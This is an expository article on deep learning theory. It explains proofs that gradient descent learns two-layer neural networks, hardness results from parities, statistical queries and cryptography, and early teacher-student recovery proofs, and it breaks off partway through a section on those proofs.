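# Proofs that gradient descent learns two-layer networks, and why they do not show hierarchical learning

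## What does it mean to prove that a two-layer network learns?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. Almost everyone trains networks with some form of gradient descent, which works much better in practice than theory can yet explain. To help explain why, some deep learning theorists choose a kind of network, a kind of data and a training procedure, and then prove that the procedure produces a network that predicts well.

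Most of these proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer, the simplest kind in which training can still discover something about the data. They have appeared since about 2014 and now cover fairly broad families of problems. In 2020 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li argued that a learner that trains only one layer of features is not learning hierarchically, whatever else it achieves.

### The network and its layers

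The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, for instance the pixel values of a small image. The network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Each of the $m$ terms comes from one hidden unit. The unit takes the inner product of the input with its own vector of hidden weights $w_i$, adds a number $b_i$ (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation. The output layer multiplies the results by the output weights $a_i$ and adds them up. The number of hidden units, $m$, is the width. A common activation is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

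Unit $i$ computes the feature $\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$. This feature depends on the input $x$ only through its component in the direction $w_i$, so moving $x$ at right angles to $w_i$ leaves the feature unchanged. Training the hidden weights therefore amounts to choosing directions in a $d$-dimensional space. Without the nonlinearity $\sigma$, the sum would be a linear function plus a constant, however many units it had.

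Authors count the layers of this network differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, call it a two-layer network. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, count the linear maps, which gives depth 2, while Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, count the hidden layers, which gives depth 1. In some older papers, the input also counts as a layer, which gives three. The convention here is to count layers of weights, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer and a linear output, and a three-layer network has two hidden layers. "One-hidden-layer" and "shallow" mean the same as "two-layer".

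### Gradient descent, with fresh or reused examples

Suppose an unknown target function $f^*$ produces the labels, so that each example is a pair $(x,y)$ with $y=f^*(x)$. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on one example; take half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the hidden weights of unit $i$, a step of size $\eta$ on a single example is

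$$w_i \leftarrow w_i-\eta\,(f(x)-y)\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,x.$$

So $w_i$ moves parallel to the input $x$, by an amount that grows with the current error and the unit's output weight. For a ReLU, the factor $\sigma'$ is 1 if the unit is active on that input and 0 otherwise, so $w_i$ doesn't change when the unit is inactive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example or a small batch for each step instead of averaging over all the data.

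The mathematics depends a good deal on where the examples come from. In one-pass SGD, also called online SGD, every step draws a new example from the true distribution. *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Two-layer Neural Networks* (2021) studies this setting. $T$ steps use $T$ examples, and each example is independent of the weights it updates, so on average the step points in the same direction as it would if the learner knew the whole distribution.

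Training on a fixed set breaks that independence. After the first pass, the weights depend on the examples that the next pass will use, so a proof typically has to control the gradient at once for all the weights that training might reach. According to *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026), this is why analyses of full-batch training have often given worse bounds than analyses of one-pass SGD. These worse bounds are a limitation of the proofs, and reusing examples can help training. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) explains how two steps on the same data implicitly apply a nonlinear transformation to the labels, which lets SGD learn some targets from fewer examples.

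### Approximation, optimisation, generalisation

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) separates three conditions that must all hold before a trained network is useful: some network of the chosen form comes close to the target, training finds such a network, and that network does well on new data. The common claim that "neural networks can learn any function" does not distinguish between these conditions.

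For approximation, the famous result is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, Kurt Hornik and others proved versions of it in the late 1980s, showing that two-layer networks can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. A later version holds for every continuous activation that is not a polynomial. Zhao gives a construction that makes the one-dimensional case almost obvious. Each unit's activation jumps from 0 to 1 at its own grid point, and its output weight is the change in the target since the previous grid point. The network's output then equals the target's value at the last grid point passed. If the target has slope at most $\rho$, a grid spacing of $\varepsilon/\rho$ keeps the error below $\varepsilon$.

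With $d$ input variables, the same idea needs about $(\rho/\varepsilon)^d$ grid cells. For $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is ten cells for one variable and ten billion for ten. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that functions whose Fourier transform has little weight at high frequencies can be approximated without a grid, with $k$ hidden units reaching a squared error proportional to $1/k$. But his theorem, too, only establishes that a good network exists. The proof picks the hidden units by sampling from a formula for the target, so it requires knowing the function that a learner is trying to find.

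The optimisation question is whether gradient descent reaches a low loss. The loss is not a convex function of the hidden weights, so training may settle at a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, while the loss is still high. As Jiao and colleagues point out, proving that training converges to a stationary point does not bound how far its loss is from the best achievable. A large body of statistical work avoids this problem. Suh and Cheng describe many results that give precise error rates for the network with the lowest training loss, but these results assume that this network can be found, which is most of what a proof about gradient descent needs to show.

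A proof that a network learns must also show that it generalises. Low training error is weak evidence of this, because a large enough network can memorise its examples. The classical remedy is to keep the network small relative to the data, which trades approximation error against generalisation error. But networks in use often have far more weights than the best trade-off allows, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) observes, and sometimes so many that classical theory would predict failure. A proof that a wide network generalises therefore needs a better argument than counting its weights.

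A single inequality ties the three together. Write $R(f)$ for the population risk, the average loss on new data, and $R^*$ for the lowest risk any predictor can reach. Jiao and colleagues bound the expected excess risk of the trained network $\hat f$ by

$$R(\hat f)-R^*\;\le\;E_{\text{app}}+E_{\text{opt}}+2E_{\text{stat}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{app}}$ is the excess risk of the best network of the chosen form, and $E_{\text{opt}}$ is the gap between the training loss that the algorithm reached and the lowest possible one. The statistical error $E_{\text{stat}}$ is the largest difference, over all networks of that form, between training loss and population risk, which is the expected loss on new data. The bound follows because the trained network's population risk exceeds its training loss by at most $E_{\text{stat}}$, its training loss exceeds that of the best network by at most $E_{\text{opt}}$,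 and the best network's training loss exceeds its population risk by at most $E_{\text{stat}}$. The best network's own excess risk adds the final term, $E_{\text{app}}$. Proofs for one-pass SGD can be shorter, since they can follow the population risk directly when every step uses fresh examples.

Even all three together would not make an interesting theorem without a limit on the resources the learner uses. Suppose the target depends on one unknown direction in $d$-dimensional space. A learner could test every direction on a fine grid. In many such problems, a number of examples proportional to $d$ would be enough to identify the right candidate, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with $d$, and for $d=100$ no computer would finish. A learnability theorem must therefore bound both the running time and the sample complexity, which is the number of examples needed to reach a given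 error, by a polynomial in $d$. The exponent also matters: leaving constants aside, at $d=1{,}000$ a sample complexity of $d$ means a thousand examples, while $d^3$ means a billion. Hardness results make a polynomial guarantee for arbitrary targets implausible, so every theorem restricts the problem in some way.

### What a theorem specifies

The conditions at the start of the theorem specify its restrictions: the input distribution, the allowed targets, the network's width, the initial weights, the algorithm and the resulting error. Two recent results on Gaussian inputs, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues and the one in Zheng's *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026), show how much these details can differ between theorems with similar main claims.

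| | Zhang and colleagues | Zheng |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions | Standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions |
| Target | A polynomial of constant degree in a constant number of unknown directions | A ReLU network with $k$ units, no biases, and positive output weights that sum to at most 1 |
| Width of the learned network | Grows more slowly than any power of $d$ | At most $k+\min(k,d)$ |
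| Starting weights | Very small random hidden weights, in pairs with opposite output weights, so that the output starts at zero | None: the method is not gradient descent |
| Algorithm | Gradient descent on the hidden weights, then on the output weights with a second set of examples | Estimates Hermite moments of the data, compresses them and reads off directions |
| Error | Tends to zero as $d$ grows | Squared error $\varepsilon$ |
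| Cost | About $d$ examples and $d^2$ time | Polynomial in examples and arithmetic operations |

Zheng's target is itself a two-layer network, and the theorem, unusually, makes no assumption about how far apart its hidden directions lie. It shows that some efficient algorithm learns these networks, but leaves open whether gradient descent does. Zhang and colleagues do analyse gradient descent, in a simplified version that trains the layers in turn and redraws the biases in between. They also need an extra condition, roughly that every hidden direction affects the second-order statistics of the data.

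More exactly, the requirement of "about $d$ examples" is proportional to $d^{\,1+2\sqrt{\log\kappa/\log d}}$ times $\kappa^2$ and a logarithmic factor, where $\kappa$ measures how much stronger the most visible direction is than the least visible one. The exponent approaches 1 as $d$ grows, but slowly. For $\kappa=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, it is still about 1.55.

Theorems also differ in what they assume about the labels. In realisable learning, some function in the theorem's class produces the labels exactly. In agnostic learning the labels can be anything, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best function in the class. Zheng covers arbitrary labels and also an intermediate case where the labels are noisy but their average at each input is given by a network of the right kind. Dropping the condition on the average raises the width of the learned network to the order of $k\log(2/\varepsilon)$.

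### Hermite polynomials

Both theorems assume Gaussian inputs, and so do many others. Few real datasets look like that. The attraction is a set of polynomials that turns averages over a $d$-dimensional Gaussian into simple algebra. For a single standard Gaussian variable $z$, the first normalised Hermite polynomials are

$$h_0=1,\qquad h_1=z,\qquad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

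Each Hermite polynomial has average square 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Every function of $z$ with a finite average square is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, much as a sound wave is a sum of pure tones. For example, $z^2=1+\sqrt2\,h_2$. The ReLU's expansion has infinitely many terms, starting with $0.40+0.50\,h_1+0.28\,h_2$, but no $h_3$ term.

The proofs rely above all on one identity, which *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) lists among the standard facts. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$ and a standard Gaussian input $x$,

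$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_i(u\cdot x)\,h_j(v\cdot x)\big]=\begin{cases}(u\cdot v)^i & \text{if } i=j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The case $i=j=2$ takes only a few lines. Put $s=u\cdot x$, $t=v\cdot x$ and $\rho=u\cdot v$. Both $s$ and $t$ are standard Gaussians, with correlation $\rho$, so $t=\rho s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,r$ for a third standard Gaussian $r$ independent of $s$. Since $\mathbb{E}[s^4]=3$,

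$$\mathbb{E}[s^2t^2]=3\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)=1+2\rho^2,$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[h_2(s)h_2(t)]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[s^2t^2]-1\big)=\rho^2.$$

Now let the target be $h_2(u\cdot x)$ for an unknown direction $u$, and let the network be a single unit $h_2(w\cdot x)$ with $w$ of length 1. By the identity, the average of half the squared error is $1-(w\cdot u)^2$. Although $w$ has $d$ coordinates, this error depends only on one number, the overlap $w\cdot u$.

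This example shows the difference between approximation and optimisation. The network can represent the target exactly, because $w=u$ gives zero error. But the derivative of the loss with respect to the overlap is $-2(w\cdot u)$, which vanishes when $w$ is at right angles to $u$, and in high dimension a random starting direction is very nearly at right angles to $u$. The typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$, which makes the slope about 0.02 in size. If $h_3$ replaces $h_2$ in both places, the loss becomes $1-(w\cdot u)^3$ and the slope at the same starting point falls to about 0.0003. Gradient descent has to detect this slope through the noise of individual examples, and a smaller slope takes more examples to detect. For targets with several hidden directions, theorists use a multivariate version of the same polynomials, as in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index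 Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026).

In hierarchical learning, each layer builds its features from the features that lower layers have learned. Does a proof that gradient descent finds good directions for one hidden layer show anything about this kind of learning? If not, have the theorems about deeper networks shown it?

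## Why must every such proof make assumptions?

A theorem without assumptions would have to cover every training set, every input distribution and every target. Since the late 1980s there has been good evidence that no efficient algorithm can succeed in all these cases. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied almost the smallest possible two-layer network, with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs +1 or −1, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network label every example in a given list correctly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every list.

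### What NP-hardness does and doesn't rule out

The proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle into training data. The puzzle is to divide a finite set into two parts so that neither part contains the whole of any subset on a given list. For example, if the set is {1, 2, 3} and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the elements become the negative examples (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The positive examples are the origin and the sum of the points in each subset, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1).

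Each hidden unit defines a plane that cuts some negative points off from the origin. No plane can cut off both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), because it would also cut off their sum (1,1,0), which must stay on the origin's side. So two planes that fit the data give a valid division, here {1, 3} and {2}, and a valid division gives two such planes. Six extra examples force the output unit to combine the planes in this way.

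Blum and Rivest's NP-completeness result is about fitting an artificial training set exactly with a network of a fixed size. A different network may fit the same data easily. For example, training can still be NP-complete when the output unit computes the exclusive-or of the hidden units. But a single threshold unit that also receives all products of pairs of inputs can fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

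Theorists call a learner proper if it must output a function from the target's class, and improper if it may output anything that predicts well. Gradient descent on a network wider than the target is improper, so the three-node theorem doesn't limit it. Another NP-hardness proof is unlikely to limit it either. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, think such a proof for improper learners would require a dramatic breakthrough in complexity theory. The known limits on improper learners either apply only to restricted kinds of algorithm or rely on an assumption from cryptography.

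### Why gradients fail on parities

The simplest restriction is to consider only gradient-based methods. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies how they learn parities. The input is $d$ random bits, and the label is +1 if a secret subset of them contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number.

Write $h$ for the target, $p$ for the network and $g$ for the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for that weight is

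$$\mathbb{E}[(p-h)\,g]=\mathbb{E}[p\,g]-\mathbb{E}[h\,g].$$

Only $\mathbb{E}[h\,g]$ depends on the target. Take $d=3$ and a ReLU unit with output weight 1 that is active when at least two bits are 1. The $g$ for the unit's bias is 1 on the four inputs where the unit is active and 0 on the other four. The eight possible targets give the following values of $\mathbb{E}[h\,g]$.

| Target | How many such targets | $\mathbb{E}[h\,g]$ |
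|---|---|---|
| Parity of no bits (always +1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Parity of one bit | 3 | −0.25 |
| Parity of two bits | 3 | 0 |
| Parity of all three bits | 1 | 0.25 |

The squares of the eight values add up to 0.5, the average of $g^2$. However the network is built, the squared correlations of $g$ with all the parities sum to $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, because the parities are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. With three bits, that total is divided among eight targets, giving a typical correlation of 0.25, and with $d$ bits it is divided among $2^d$.

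For $d=30$ and the same $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, the typical correlation is about 0.00002. Sampling noise falls to that level only when the batch has about $2^{30}$ examples, roughly a billion. More generally, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the loss gradient across a family of orthogonal targets is at most $G^2/|\mathcal H|$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of targets and $G^2$ bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Making the network deeper or wider can't help unless $G^2$ becomes exponentially large. In their experiment, at around $d=30$, a two-layer ReLU network of width $10d$ did no better than guessing, even though it was wide enough to represent every parity.

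But parities are easy for other algorithms. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown subset, so Gaussian elimination finds the subset from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

The variance bound is strong evidence that gradient descent fails, but it isn't quite a proof. It holds at any fixed setting of the weights, and *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could still reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs. The bound also averages over targets, so it doesn't explain why networks fail on one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) addressed this second gap by fixing the target and averaging over random hidden weights. They proved that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, on a two-layer ReLU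 network with Gaussian starting weights, needs a number of steps exponential in the size of the parity to make meaningful progress. Their proof uses a linear loss, and with typical settings it applies only to parities over at least several hundred bits, whereas experiments already stall at 30.

### Statistical and correlational queries

The parity argument generalises to the statistical query model, an abstract model of learning from averages that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. Instead of seeing individual examples, the learner chooses a suitably bounded function $\phi(x,y)$ of the input and label, and receives $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]$ with an error of up to $\tau$, the tolerance. A correlational query is the special case $\phi(x,y)=y\,g(x)$. Estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, so proving that the learner needs a tiny tolerance in effect proves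 that it needs many examples.

Gradient descent with the squared loss needs only correlational queries because the label enters the gradient only through its product with $g$, as the formula for the parity gradient shows. Other losses can need general statistical queries. In both cases, the query model covers full gradients, gradients with added noise, and averages over large fresh batches.

Statistical-query lower bounds don't cover SGD on single examples or very small batches. An average of $b$ zero-one values is a multiple of $1/b$, so an error below $1/(2b)$ reveals the exact count. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that a learner with queries this precise can extract individual examples and so simulate any algorithm that learns from examples. SGD on a contrived network can even carry out Gaussian elimination. It is therefore impossible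 to prove unconditionally that SGD can't efficiently learn some efficiently learnable class. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) also notes that unconditional lower bounds for SGD would prove P ≠ NP.

If the labels are all +1 or −1, correlational queries are as powerful as general statistical queries, because any $\phi(x,y)$ splits into a part without the label and a part proportional to it. With real-valued labels, the two differ a great deal. Suppose the target is $y=h_3(u\cdot x)$ on Gaussian inputs, and a guess $v$ has overlap 0.01 with $u$. The correlational query $y\,h_3(v\cdot x)$ averages $0.01^3$, or one millionth. The query $y^2h_2(v\cdot x)$, which squares the label first, averages about 0.0004. Its noise is about ten times larger, but its signal-to-noise ratio is still about forty times higher. Reusing a batch also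 transforms the labels, so it can let SGD do better than the correlational bounds allow.

### Hard two-layer targets on Gaussian inputs

In 2020 two groups independently proved that Gaussian inputs and exact labels from a small two-layer network do not make the problem easy, at least for algorithms limited to correlational queries.

Goel and colleagues built two-layer networks that behave like parities. With four ReLU units on two of the $d$ coordinates, the target is

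$$\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)+\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{-x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

This equals $\sqrt2\min(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ with the sign of $x_1x_2$, so flipping the sign of either coordinate flips the sign of the output. The same network on a different pair of coordinates is orthogonal to this one, because flipping the sign of a coordinate that only one of them uses flips the sign of their product, so the product averages to zero. With $k$ units, the construction uses $\log_2 k$ coordinates, and the number of possible subsets of that size grows like $d$ to a power proportional to $\log k$.

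Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a stronger bound, whose exponent is proportional to $k$. They arranged ReLUs in a plane so that positive and negative output weights cancel all low-order Hermite terms, then gave the plane a random orientation in $d$ dimensions. Two random planes are nearly at right angles, and the correlation between their targets is roughly the $k$th power of the planes' small overlap. The bound is still polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $k$, but it becomes superpolynomial when $k$ grows with $d$.

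### Bounds from cryptography

Correlational bounds leave open whether a cleverer algorithm would succeed. Cryptographic bounds cover every polynomial-time algorithm, provided that some problem believed to be hard is in fact hard. The argument is that if a network can compute labels that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from coin flips, then no such algorithm can learn to predict them, whatever kind of function it outputs.

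Daniely and Vardi used local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a secret string of random bits into a longer string. Each bit of the longer string depends on only a constant number of secret bits. In their reduction, each input encodes which secret bits to use, and its label is the resulting output bit. The reduction implies that two-layer ReLU networks are hard to learn on Boolean inputs if the input distribution is unrestricted, even when the number of hidden units grows arbitrarily slowly.

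The proof reaches Gaussian inputs by converting Boolean examples. Each bit is given a random Gaussian magnitude, so that the bit becomes the sign of a Gaussian coordinate. A ReLU network can't compute signs exactly, because it is continuous, so the converted target subtracts a large penalty whenever a coordinate is too close to zero, and a final ReLU then sets the label to zero. The conversion doesn't require knowing the target, so a learner for the Gaussian problem would also solve the Boolean one. It does require extra layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) needs one layer fewer, and also proves a bound for general statistical queries without a cryptographic assumption.

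That left open the case of two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that these networks are hard to learn when the labels carry a little Gaussian noise. Even doing slightly better than always predicting the mean is hard, assuming that quantum computers can't approximate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The target function in their proof depends on only one direction of the input, but it oscillates very rapidly along that direction. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) extended lattice-based hardness to noise-free networks with two hidden layers and inputs on a uniform finite grid.

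| Result | Target | Inputs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues (2020) | One hidden layer, $k$ units, no biases | Gaussian | $d^{\Omega(\log k)}$ correlational queries, even at tolerance $d^{-\Omega(\log k)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) | One hidden layer, $k$ ReLUs, output weights of both signs | Gaussian | Correlational queries of accuracy $d^{-\Omega(k)}$, or $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ of them |
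| Daniely and Vardi (2021) | One hidden layer, any growing number of ReLUs | Worst-case distribution on $\{0,1\}^d$ | No polynomial-time learner, if local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Daniely and Vardi (2021) | Three hidden layers, counting the ReLU on the output | Gaussian | Same |
| Chen and colleagues (2022) | Two hidden layers, polynomial size | Gaussian | Superpolynomially many statistical queries, or negligible tolerance; no polynomial-time learner if "learning with rounding" is hard |
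| Chen and colleagues (2022) | One hidden layer | Uniform on $\{0,1\}^d$ | No polynomial-time learner, under the same assumption |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | One hidden layer, width growing faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$, slightly noisy labels | Gaussian | No polynomial-time learner, if the lattice problem is hard |
| *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) | Two hidden layers, polynomial size | Uniform on a finite grid | No polynomial-time learner, if worst-case lattice problems are hard |

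Here $\Omega(\cdot)$ means "at least a constant times". All of these bounds concern whole classes of targets. They imply that expressive classes contain some very hard members, but not that the networks people train in practice are unlearnable. Zhao stresses the same point about an earlier cryptographic result.

### Which restrictions escape

A positive theorem has to exclude these hard members. One way is to require positive output weights. By the Hermite identity, the average of $y\,h_p(v\cdot x)$ for a sum of ReLUs with unit hidden vectors $w_i$ and output weights $\beta_i$ is proportional to

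$$\sum_i \beta_i\,(v\cdot w_i)^p.$$

If $p$ is even and every $\beta_i$ is positive, the terms in this sum cannot cancel, so a direction $v$ close to some $w_i$ gives a visible signal. The 2020 lower bound depended on that cancellation. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm finds rough directions from high-order averages, refines them with steps on the sphere and discards duplicates. Zheng had posted essentially the same main result shortly before, though Diakonikolas and colleagues say most of the proof details were missing.

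With both positive and negative output weights, the best known running time is exponential in $k$. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for Gaussian inputs, no biases and exact labels.

Many theorems also require the hidden weight vectors to be nearly orthogonal, or at least linearly independent by a clear margin. Both 2020 constructions violate this requirement badly, because one puts $k$ vectors in a $\log_2 k$-dimensional space and the other puts all of its vectors in a plane.

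Limiting the number of relevant directions also helps, but it isn't enough on its own, since a hard target may have only one or two. The link function, which maps the projections of the input to the label, also matters. A polynomial of constant degree can't oscillate like the lattice-based target. For polynomials that depend on a constant number of directions, *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes an algorithm that transforms the labels first and needs only about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. But if the number of directions grows as even a small power of $d$, the complexity can be an arbitrarily large power of $d$, including for algorithms that use general statistical queries.

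Two-layer ReLU networks with arbitrary output weights can also be learned in polynomial time if the learner may choose its own inputs and ask for their labels. Chen and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks of some constant depth cannot be learned in polynomial time even with such queries. Theorems about deeper networks therefore need their own restrictions, and in a proof of hierarchical learning those restrictions must still leave the higher layers something to learn.

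## How did the first proofs recover a hidden network?

In the teacher-student or "planted" setting, a small two-layer network with unknown weights, the teacher, labels Gaussian inputs. A second network of the same shape, the student, must recover the teacher's weights from these examples. Because the networks have the same shape, some setting of the student's weights gives zero loss, so there is no approximation error. A student that recovers the teacher's weights also generalises, since it predicts correctly on new inputs. The remaining question is whether gradient descent gets from its starting weights to the right ones.

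A hidden network's weights can be recovered only up to changes that leave its function the same. Reordering the hidden units is one such change. With ReLUs, doubling a unit's hidden weights and halving its output weight is another. Many proofs rule out the second change by fixing every output weight at 1.

### One ReLU unit

Let the teacher be $\sigma(v\cdot x)$ and the student $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, with no biases, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $w$ and $v$. A ReLU is active on half of all Gaussian inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)^2]=\tfrac12|w|^2$. The average of half the squared error is therefore

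$$L(w)=\tfrac14|w|^2-K(w,v)+\tfrac14|v|^2,\qquad K(w,v)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(v\cdot x)].$$

Only the part of $x$ in the plane of $w$ and $v$ affects $K$. Measure the input's angle $\varphi$ in that plane from $w$. Both units are active when $\varphi$ lies between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and the squared radius averages 2, so

$$K(w,v)=\frac{|w||v|}{\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi=\frac{|w||v|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

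The bracket has derivative $-(\pi-\theta)\sin\theta$ with respect to $\theta$. When $w$ changes, both $|w|$ and $\theta$ change, and the two contributions containing $\cos\theta$ cancel. This leaves

$$\nabla_w K=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(|v|\sin\theta\,\frac{w}{|w|}+(\pi-\theta)\,v\Big).$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ is then

$$w\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2}+\frac{\eta\,|v|\sin\theta}{2\pi|w|}\Big)\,w+\frac{\eta\,(\pi-\theta)}{2\pi}\,v.$$

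For $\eta<2$ and $\theta<\pi$, both coefficients are positive, so the new $w$ lies between the old $w$ and $v$, and the angle shrinks. The exception is when the initial $w$ points exactly away from $v$, which almost never happens with a random draw.

For example, take $v=(1,0)$, $w=(0,1)$ and $\eta=1$. The gradient is $(-0.25,\,0.34)$, so the step moves $w$ to $(0.25,\,0.66)$. The angle between $w$ and $v$ falls from 90° to 69°, and the loss falls from 0.34 to 0.19. A second step reduces the angle to 44°.

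A typical random start in high dimension is nearly at right angles to $v$. The gradient there almost vanished for the target $h_2$, but it doesn't for the ReLU, because the ReLU's Hermite expansion contains the term $0.50\,h_1$. The square of that coefficient, 0.25, is the coefficient of $v$ in the first step.

### Four ways to handle several units

With several units, the loss adds up $K$ over all pairs:

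$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}K(w_i,w_j)-\sum_{i,j}K(w_i,v_j)+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}K(v_i,v_j).$$

Each student unit now moves towards a mixture of all the teacher's directions, and the other student units affect its path, so there is no longer a single angle that has to shrink. In 2017, four papers got around this problem in different ways.

*Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2017) gives all the units the same weights, so the analysis still involves only one angle. The network cuts the input into $k$ non-overlapping patches, applies one filter $w$ to each patch, and averages the resulting ReLUs. Gradient descent trains only the filter. Different patches use different coordinates, so the units' weight vectors are always at right angles to each other, and the loss depends only on $|w|$ and the angle between $w$ and the teacher's filter. Each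 step again makes the new $w$ a combination of the old $w$ and the teacher's filter, with positive coefficients.

A new saddle point appears on the far side of the origin, at about $-0.49$ times the teacher's filter when $k=4$. From most random starts, gradient descent avoids it and reaches a loss of order $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The proof uses exact averages over the Gaussian distribution, so it gives no sample complexity.

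This result requires that the patches don't overlap. Brutzkus and Globerson also studied a filter with two weights that slides along one coordinate at a time, so its patches overlap. If the teacher's filter is $(-1,1)$ and the learned filter starts with a positive first weight and a negative second weight, gradient descent never changes those signs, so at least a quarter of random starts fail. In their experiments with other overlapping filters, at least one start in 17 succeeded for every target, so a few dozen restarts would usually be enough.

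*Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Li and Yuan, 2017) allows $d$ separate units but keeps each one near its own coordinate axis. Unit $i$ has the weight vector $e_i+w_i$, where $e_i$ is the fixed unit vector along axis $i$. Training changes only the $w_i$, and every output weight stays at 1. The matrix $W$ of all the $w_i$ must have a small spectral norm, both at the start of training and in the teacher, so it can't stretch any vector by more than a small constant factor. The fixed vectors $e_i$ match each student unit to a teacher unit in advance.

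SGD still doesn't head straight for the teacher. Let $g$ be the total length of the teacher's weight vectors minus the total length of the student's. When $g$ is large, each unit's gradient contains a large term along the unit's own direction, and the whole step may lead away from the teacher's weights $W^*$. But this term also corrects the lengths, so $g$ shrinks steadily in this first phase. In the second phase $g$ is small, and Li and Yuan prove that

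$$\langle-\nabla L(W),\,W^*-W\rangle>0.03\,\|W^*-W\|^2.$$

So the downhill direction always points partly towards $W^*$, even though the loss isn't convex. With small enough steps, SGD gets as close to $W^*$ as desired.

In *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) needed only linearly independent hidden vectors, but they had to use a method other than gradient descent to find a good starting point. They first averaged $y\,(xx^\top-I)$ over the data, which gives a weighted sum of the matrices $\bar w_i\bar w_i^\top$, where $\bar w_i$ is the direction of the teacher's $i$th hidden vector. From this sum they found the subspace that contains all these directions.

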